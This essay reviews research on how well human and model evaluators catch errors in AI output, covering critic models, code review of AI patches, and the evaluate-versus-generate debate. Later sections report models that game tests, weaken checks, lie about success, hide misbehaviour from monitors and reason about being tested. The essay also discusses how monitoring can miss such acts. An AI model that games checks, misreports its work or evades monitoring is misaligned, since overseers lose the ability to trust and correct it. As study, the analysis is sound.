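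A stricter form of open consultancy would close this gap. In the version Roger described in 2024, the model picks an answer and defends it, a judge states how likely the answer is to be right, and that probability becomes the model's reward. According to Recchia and colleagues, Roger argues that a new supervision method should have to beat this trained consultant. Recchia's group agrees that this would be a harder test than their own, which omitted the training. Neither Bowman and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues trained their advisers on the judges' verdicts.

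In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the reactions of a non-expert, played by another language model. The task was to write the requirements for a website. The simulated user began with a single sentence, such as a wish to build a recipe-sharing site. An interviewing model then broke the project into small decisions and asked the user to choose between options or rank them. The user could also answer "don't know" or "don't care". A writing model turned the results into a full document. The researchers scored the document by the share of the user's actual requirements that it met, using a detailed description that a model had prepared in advance from a real website.

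Over 37 cases with a simulated user and a language model as the marker, the structured questions raised the score with GPT-5 to 0.67, from 0.50 with free conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.55, which is the source of the paper's headline improvement of 54%. But Google's coding tool had scored 0.46 with the same model and no conversation, so the gain over that tool was about 19%. The test with a real user involved one person and ten cases, and the score rose as the person answered more questions.

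Zhou and colleagues then rewarded the interviewing model for avoiding questions that the simulated user didn't care about. With the set-up used in training, the average score rose only from 0.527 to 0.536. It improved on the two parts of the document covered by the training, but fell on the other three from an average of 0.500 to 0.487. With GPT-5 as the writer, those three parts improved slightly. The results show little benefit and no clear harm from training on the weaker party's reactions. They are also a poor test of whether such training teaches a model to mislead. The user was choosing what to build, and a convincing falsehood would do little to raise the interviewing model's reward, which depended only on asking about things the user cared about.

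## How much human reviewers catch

The participants in the sandwiching experiments did not know the subjects they were given. In companies, people who know the work, such as programmers who review code, do much of the checking. To find out how many errors these reviewers catch, researchers have planted errors and counted how many were found, or have asked expert reviewers to review work that had already passed an automatic check.

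### Planted flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) paid labellers to list everything wrong with a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The texts ran to roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, and the labellers had no time limit. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote others, sometimes deliberately hiding a flaw. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

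| | Alone | With the model's criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Model-written summaries in which labellers found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid, misleading summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Labellers who see eight ready-made criticisms might accept bad ones. To check for this, the researchers asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge which criticisms were valid, and the share judged valid hardly changed. Seeing the criticisms also made little difference to how long the work took.

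The task required no special knowledge, but even with help, labellers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Limited effort may be part of the reason, since they were told to read only as much of the text as they needed.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better criticisms of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. But when they also trained the models to predict whether an answer had a flaw, they found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. Such an assistant may therefore detect a flaw without pointing it out to the person it is helping.

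### CriticGPT and bugs in code

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to programming. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to comment on Python code written by ChatGPT. To get known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's answers. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

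The human reviewers were contractors from the pool whose ratings trained ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and look things up, and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still each caught substantially more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote brief reviews, then because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough, and lastly because the bugs were difficult.

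In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass the check. A reviewer who tried the function on a few ordinary paths would have seen nothing wrong.

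The researchers also tested the critic on natural errors, using code in which a ChatGPT rater had spotted a bug. Other contractors compared the reviews without knowing their source.

| Who reviewed the code | Real problems found | Invented bugs and trivial complaints | Preferred to a contractor's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest | not applicable |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most | 62.8% |
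| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | In between | 60.4% |

Contractors working with CriticGPT contributed mainly by deleting its comments, and less often added their own. The deletions were useful because CriticGPT still invented bugs at a high rate, and its longer lists of complaints contained more real bugs but also more invented ones. The researchers could adjust the length of the list, but they did not know which balance of real and invented bugs would produce the best training data.

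They then ran a version of the critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked as flawless. Most of this data was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the criticism and, in 24% of these cases, found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second person who rated "flawless" answers without any criticism found such a problem 6% of the time.

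The two percentages have different bases, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of all answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total. That would match the unaided raters' 6%, with a quarter of the reading. Nobody checked independently whether the lower ratings were right, and a persuasive critique could lead a rater to accept a false complaint. The result is still fairly strong evidence that a "flawless" label from one rater is less reliable than it seems.

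In the least encouraging result, reported in an appendix, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a difficult contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They could not run the code, and the critic's comments did not significantly help them. The researchers could assemble pairs that people struggled to tell apart by sampling many solutions, without training a model on the contractors' verdicts. This comes close to an evaluation crossover for these contractors when they can't run code. The test suite could still separate the two solutions, so the best available evaluator had not failed.

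McAleese and colleagues conclude that language models have passed the point at which typical people can consistently evaluate their output without help. The evidence supports this if failing to evaluate consistently means missing many errors. But the main experiments do not measure how often people approve correct code, so they cannot show that approval had stopped being evidence of correctness. The code was also short and confined to one file, and OpenAI did not train a model on the improved reviews to see whether that model wrote better code. The researchers warn that a critic model may introduce consistent errors into the ratings, which the model being trained could then learn to exploit.

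### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Planted bugs are limited to those their author could think of. METR instead asked what people would find in ordinary code that had passed its tests.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken the programmers of two large open-source projects 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the projects' tests in 38% of its runs, and it was very unlikely to have tampered with them because it could not see them. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and found none ready to merge into the main version.

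Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the details are anecdotal, but they illustrate what tests can miss. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other problems such as hard-to-maintain code. In one, the main function was wrong even though it had passed every test. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a pull request that had passed, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

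A larger study by METR (2026) addressed several weaknesses of the first. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a model or a person had written each one. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

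The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the same projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Expert judgement is evidently noisy, although the maintainers considered these patches about 90% complete on average, so many of the disagreements must have been over details. METR used the 68% as a ceiling:

Adjusted score = share of the model's patches accepted / 0.68

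A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24.2 percentage points lower than under the automatic tests (standard error 2.7), and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, but others only because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Patches rejected only for style can still be correct, so the rejection rate is not a false positive rate in the sense used so far. Yao and colleagues counted a pass as false only if a new test could demonstrate the failure, and found a false positive rate of about a third on a different set of benchmarks.

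METR acknowledges that the comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models, which had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the models. METR found weak evidence that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but the difference largely disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available when released. Models released since the study may do better on both measures.

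The maintainers in METR's study found many problems that the tests had missed, but METR had no more reliable check to measure how many the maintainers missed. Wen and colleagues did have a more reliable check, a larger set of tests. Their programmers approved almost half of the trained model's wrong programs after spending about nine minutes on each. The contractors in the CriticGPT study spent 50 minutes and still missed bugs that a model found. More time probably helps, but none of these studies varied it.

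### Twice the output, the same reviewers

Unlike the maintainers METR paid by the hour, reviewers in a company have a queue to get through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of all pull requests to AI.

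| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Developers chose when to start using AI, so the study cannot show exactly how much of the increase AI caused. The preferred estimate of He and colleagues is a factor of about 1.5. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled each reviewer's load.

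The effect on review time is simple arithmetic:

Time per change = reviewers' total hours / number of changes

Suppose a team's reviewers have 100 hours a month, and each change grows from 35 to 61 lines, as the median did at the company. The hours are invented, because He et al. recorded how long pull requests waited but not how long people spent reading them.

| | Before | Output doubles | Output doubles and changes grow |
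|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Lines per change | 35 | 35 | 61 |
| Minutes per change | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Seconds per line | 51 | 26 | 15 |

Counting pull requests alone would suggest that scrutiny had halved. Measured per line, it has fallen by about 70%.

A team can protect the time it spends on some changes by not reviewing others. The company did this to some extent. With human review down from 89% to 68% of pull requests, the number that each reviewer actually looked at rose by a factor of

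3.1 × (0.68 / 0.89) / 1.5 ≈ 1.6

If reviewers' hours stayed the same, the time spent on each reviewed change would fall from 30 minutes to 19, instead of to 15, but almost a third of all changes would get no human review.

The comment counts are also consistent with limited reviewer capacity. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may still have been careful, since a good change may need no comment. Reviewers do not seem to have gone easier on AI-written code. Pull requests with the company's AI label were as likely to get a human review as comparable ones without it. They drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. The reduced checking probably has more to do with the volume of pull requests than with special trust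 in AI.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. It would probably have risen if reviewers had let more faulty code through, and He and colleagues read the fall as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

It may well be right that quality held up. But a revert requires someone to notice the fault, so the rate combines two quantities:

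Revert rate = share of merged changes that are faulty × share of those faults that someone finds and reverts

A 2% revert rate could mean that 4% of merged changes are faulty and developers find and revert half of them, or that 8% are faulty and they find and revert a quarter. The people who review a change are often the ones who would later recognise its faults, so lighter review could plausibly let through more faulty changes and lower the share of them that developers later find and revert. Developers can also repair a fault without reverting the change, and faults in recent code may not have surfaced yet.

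He and colleagues therefore looked for repairs as well. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so most of the difference reflects busier developers. He and colleagues tested the gap between the two effects directly and estimated it at 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests in general, but they cannot tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new.

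The merge rate is an even weaker signal because it measures how often reviewers approve changes, and their approval may mean less than it used to. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their measures covers service failures or code that will be hard to maintain. Giving experts plenty of time to review a random sample of merged changes would better show whether approval still means as much.

### Automated review in 2026

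The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what is typical. Evidence from other projects is mixed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did occur. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the median project merges almost no code without review, whether an agent or a person wrote it.

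Both can be true if a few very active projects account for most of the unreviewed changes. If one project merges 900 changes without review and nine others each review all ten of theirs, 91% of the changes have had no review, but the median project has reviewed everything. *3100 Opinions* also found that projects that skip review do so selectively, merging 69% of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This makes sense if changes to tests are low-risk, but it is more concerning when those tests are also used to check the agents' other work.

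*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between human review of AI-assisted and other pull requests in a sample of 224 organisations. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI most heavily more than how reviewers treat AI code. Human comments per thousand lines have declined. People can be quite thorough when they do review AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

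Model-assisted review has thus become common, but often in a different form from what Saunders and McAleese tested. In their experiments, a person read the model's criticisms and decided which to keep. At He and colleagues' company, AI review covered more pull requests than human review within months of the target, and it partly replaced human review. When no person checks the model's review, invented bugs can lead an agent to "fix" working code, and real bugs that the model misses pass review.

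Today's reviewing models are much stronger than CriticGPT, so its error rates are a poor guide to theirs. He et al. note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers, and cite *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of how well these reviewers detect bugs.

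## Competing readings of the evidence

Few researchers dispute that models sometimes exploit weak evaluation, but they disagree about what this implies for stronger models. Some expect better checks to solve the problem. Others are reassured by how openly current models cheat. Pessimists see a trend that will continue however many times the checks are patched.

### Better checks as the answer

Many of the evaluators that failed had little chance of succeeding. Wen and colleagues gave readers three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the original MBPP tests tried about three inputs per program. In every documented case, a more careful check eventually exposed the errors. One possible reading is that only cursory evaluation has failed, and that developers can avoid the problem by paying for more careful checks.

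Evaluation was minimal in many of these cases. In an extreme example, the disputed RLHF experiment, the reward model had no access to the story. But the documented cases include only errors that some check exposed, and extra effort doesn't always help. OpenAI's contractors spent about 50 minutes on each program and still missed bugs that a model found, and Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in wrong answers after 20 minutes of searching.

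The optimistic conclusion also requires good checks to remain practical as models take on harder work. The usual argument that they will is that evaluating work is easier than generating it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made this case in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wrote it before most of these experiments, so he was not interpreting their results.

### Is evaluating easier than generating?

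If people with an AI assistant can judge work more easily than an equally capable AI can produce it, they can provide a training signal for work they could not do themselves. The models they train can then help them judge still harder work. Leike does not expect this to continue indefinitely, but it only has to last until AI systems can do much of the research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people want.

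*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay by a skeptic of the principle, attributes a strong version of it to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The essay notes that delegating work is generally viable if verifying solutions is generally easy. Leike supports the principle with examples from several fields, though he acknowledges complications in most of them.

| Field | Why judging looks easier | Complication |
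|---|---|---|
| Formal problems | Checking a solution is often much quicker than finding one | The general claim depends on an unproven conjecture, P ≠ NP |
| Sports and games | Spectators can tell who is winning | Evaluating a chess position well can be difficult |
| Consumer products | Buyers can compare phones they could never build | Few buyers can test what a food supplement contains |
| Employment | Managers assess work in far less time than it takes to do | Their assessments are imperfect |
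| Research | Reviewers spend hours on papers that took months | Reviewers often disagree |

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly check that it works. But a visitor can check only the parts they can see, not whether the site stores passwords safely. Similarly, someone who tried the "/safedir" function on a few ordinary files would have missed its flaw.

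Leike's evidence on research comes from an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet two committees reviewing the same paper agreed on whether to accept it 77% of the time. Because most papers are rejected, committees would often agree by chance. If each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them. With the same acceptance rate and 77% agreement, each would still reject about 46% of the papers the other accepted. Agreement was above chance, so the reviews contain some information, but this does not show that the committees were right, since the same flawed argument could have impressed both.

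The principle has clear exceptions. Leike notes that writing your signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is yours. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no single procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. The conjecture that P ≠ NP does not settle how common such exceptions are, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said the real question was whether the principle fails for the things people care about, and claimed that it holds for academic research, including alignment.

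One answer to the exceptions is that evaluators can reject whatever they cannot check. Leike imagines a model that writes code relying on its "intuition" that a large number is prime but can give no evidence for it. The evaluator should discard the code, even though it may be correct. This rejects some good work but keeps out the errors. However, it requires evaluators to know when they have failed to check something, and in the experiments they often didn't. Wen and colleagues' readers could have rejected arguments they had no time to verify, but they approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers.

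Confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is also much easier than establishing that a program has none. A critic model can therefore help a lot, but only with the flaws it mentions. Leike adds that work designed to fool the evaluator may be a lot harder to judge than ordinary work. For example, if the evaluator can't safely run a program, writing a new one might be easier than finding a flaw that someone has hidden in the old one.

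*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) states this objection more formally. A good verifier must be accurate, require few resources and be robust, meaning that a model cannot systematically earn reward for false claims. The paper argues that such verifiers exist only in formal domains, such as mathematical proofs, running programs and the rules of games, and that human raters and model judges stop being robust when models are optimised against them enough. Even this list is too broad, since the coding experiments show that running a program against a few tests is not robust either.

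The paper goes too far in claiming that a model cannot exceed its judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, even a weak judge eventually eliminates wrong answers if its error rates stay fixed. In the paper's own simulation, when a check's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, choosing the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates gave 50.2% of the gain from a perfect check. But the simulated errors were random, whereas a model can learn during training to exploit the errors that its judge makes consistently.

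Models may not always be better at checking than at generating, which matters if people rely on them for help with checking. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no advantage for checking on a set of factual questions and another that documented cases where models were better at generating. The paper suggests that developers should measure the advantage for each kind of task, but does not conclude that it is absent for factual tasks in general.

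Even if work is generally easier to check than to produce, evaluation can still fail. Suppose a program takes 1,000 hours to write and 50 hours to check properly. Checking is 20 times faster than writing, but a reviewer with ten minutes may be unable to tell whether the program works. The principle gives some reason to expect that a better evaluator exists and would take reasonable effort relative to the work. It does not imply that the evaluator used by developers will be good enough, or that they will spend the time or money a better one requires.

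*Can we safely automate alignment research* is most optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, as distinct from conceptual work. Leike has since reported a similar limit in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written at Anthropic. He says his team made little progress in 2025 on supervising hard tasks without clear measures of success, despite devoting much of its supervision research to them. He expects many current methods to work less well once people no longer understand what models are doing, but thinks people will still be able to follow an automated researcher of roughly human ability.

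### Exploits that are easy to see

Another reason for optimism is that models currently cheat in ways that people can recognise. METR reported in 2025 that agents usually described their hacks in their output and reasoning, and that their programs tended to fail in obvious ways. It argued that the hacks were therefore a useful warning and less likely to cause unnoticed damage. OpenAI also ran a classifier designed by METR on 2,752 past queries to look for hacking in o3's private reasoning. When METR's staff read the flagged cases, they found that the reasoning closely matched what the model had said in its output.

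METR warned in the same post that developers could easily lose this advantage. If they penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it, they discourage hacking but also reward hacks that the monitor misses. METR suggested repairing the exploited scoring function instead, and said it would need to look more carefully if blatant hacking disappeared. Even in 2025, not every hack was easy to find. METR searched one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a model read the runs. The two methods found five hacks in total, but only two of these turned up in both searches.

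GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating had spoiled its time-horizon measurement, but in June 2026 METR considered the model's visible misbehaviour a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring revealed cheating and concealment, it would probably also reveal more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credited OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, monitoring its use inside the company and sharing the incidents it found.

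METR added that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This concern had some basis, since in incidents that OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR had seen it reason extensively about the test environment. METR says outsiders cannot rule out this kind of learning with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

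METR's two statements are consistent, even though METR may seem to treat any result as bad news. Visible faults show that the monitoring can detect at least some misbehaviour. If the faults later disappear, either the model has improved or the monitoring has stopped working, and the lower count alone does not show which.

Transformer reports that Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned much less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. This complicates the reassurance, because the model may have been less aware of the tests, or it may have been aware and not mentioned it. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the reasoning of the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor, though the evidence came mainly from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors.

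The argument from overtness also applies to only some of the evidence. A coding agent that edits a test leaves a change that someone can find, but a persuasive wrong answer, like those Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved, may leave no trace other than the error.

### A trend that patches will not end

In a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero doubts that developers can prevent all cheating by making tests harder to exploit, although he accepts that doing so reduces it. He argues that training strengthens whatever scores well, including successful cheating, and that models can find more ways to cheat as they become more capable. When developers close one route, agents often try another, which in one case meant attacking Hugging Face.

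Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that exploitation rose by 32 to 170% after reasoning training, which supports part of this argument. All six models they tested at different levels of reasoning effort also exploited tasks more often at high effort than at low effort. But this effect was weak. The error bars overlapped for three models, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation.

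Cheating also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites an analysis in which Transluce, a research organisation, searched real coding sessions for agents that lied about having succeeded or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce classified nearly 2% of the sessions as severe cases.

Rogero acknowledges that the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. The survey makes a stronger case that exploits have become more sophisticated, but this does not necessarily mean they have become more common.

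Some developers report falling rates of misbehaviour. Leike recalls that several early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning behaved badly, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, which often hacked test cases. In Anthropic's audits, one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Sonnet 4.5 was much better behaved than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 was better still. Leike says that fairly simple changes to the training data had large effects.

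A model might behave well in an audit only because it recognises the test. Leike reports that Anthropic found a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests. After the company removed it, the model was less aware of being tested and also less misaligned. If awareness of the tests explained its good behaviour, it should have become more misaligned. But the audits cover misbehaviour in general and do not measure how often models exploit tests.

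OpenAI's figures show misbehaviour rising in one comparison between models and falling in another. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own staff, a much higher rate than GPT-5.5's. In a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

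This is encouraging, but METR had warned about the combination of fewer flags and a model that is harder to monitor. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80 cases, while a newer model receives only 40 flags. The newer model may have misbehaved 50 times, with the monitor still catching 80% of cases, or 100 times, with the monitor catching only 40%. OpenAI also found in other tests that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope, which supports the first explanation. Tests that record an agent's actions independently of its own account would provide stronger evidence.

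Results from different tests can also conflict. Thaman found no exploits by Claude Opus 4.5 on ordinary tasks, but METR reported that its successor, Opus 4.6, tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Sonnet 3.7, which Leike singled out as a model that hacks tests, had one of the lowest hacking rates in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study. To establish a trend, someone would have to run the same varied set of tests on successive models.

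Mitigations have reduced exploitation substantially in several studies. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told agents to skip tasks they could not do, invented answers to the missing task fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where they fell to 7%. Telling models not to use a specific exploit also helped with almost all of them. But the researchers expect such instructions to work less well in practice, because developers would not know every exploit in advance.

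Another method, inoculation prompting, is to tell a model during training that hacking is acceptable. Hacking then doesn't teach the model to disobey, which seems to make it less likely to misbehave in other ways. Rogero reports that researchers do not fully understand why this works and have found gaps in its protection.

The evidence shows that repairs have repeatedly left other exploits open, but not that exploitation becomes steadily more common as models improve. Even a falling rate might not be enough, because developers are giving models more work and more important work. If a model cheats half as often on four times as many tasks, the number of cheats doubles. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay whose graphs illustrate its author's intuitions, similarly argues that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has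 not kept pace with the rising stakes.

### Do models mean to mislead?

Words like "cheat" and "mislead" suggest that a model knows what it is doing and intends it. Wen and colleagues call the effect they found "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it. The model might still produce convincing errors on purpose, or it might just have learned a style that earns approval.

Researchers often avoid the question of motives by leaving them out of their definitions of the behaviour. METR says a model cheats when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues include any action that scores highly and that the developers or users did not intend.

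A system can fool people without having any concept of them. Rogero recalls an early experiment in which a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it instead, which made a human observer think it had succeeded. The claw had no general knowledge about people or what they believe. Training reinforced the behavior because it earned approval.

Language models can at least describe what their users want. Even after METR told o3 not to cheat, the model still planned to in most runs, so ignorance of what users want is probably not the whole problem. METR concluded that models like o3 seem to be misaligned with their users' goals.

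METR also considered whether models treat the tests as games in which unconventional solutions are welcome. In another version of the experiment, it told o3 that researchers would use the result in work on Alzheimer's disease. The model planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs, though METR acknowledges that the story may have been obviously artificial.

Other cases are harder to interpret. In one programming task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because training had probably taught the habit, but admitted it was unclear whether this was really cheating. In another task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden. They may have done so to raise their scores or because they had forgotten the rule.

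A model that changes its behaviour when the grader's preferences change would provide stronger evidence of a goal. Rogero describes an experiment of this kind by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The researchers trained o3 on claims about what users and developers wanted and what the grader rewarded, then tested it when the two conflicted. The model favoured the grader more at later stages of its original training. This suggests that it had learned to pursue high scores, but doesn't show that it wanted to deceive anyone.

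The evaluation crossover does not depend on the model's motives, because discrimination depends only on how often evaluators approve correct outputs and how often they approve wrong ones. Suppose one model writes faulty programs that pass simple tests because it learned to handle only easy inputs, while another predicts which tests a reviewer will run and writes its programs to pass them. If reviewers approve the same share of correct programs and the same share of faulty programs from both models, discrimination is identical, and training on the reviewers' approval gives correctness the same weight in both cases.

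Whether a model exploits gaps intentionally matters more for what happens after the developers improve the check. A model that has only learned to handle easy inputs will earn less reward once reviewers test harder ones, and further training should weaken its reliance on easy inputs, whereas one that is trying to predict the reviewers' tests may start looking for the inputs they still leave out.
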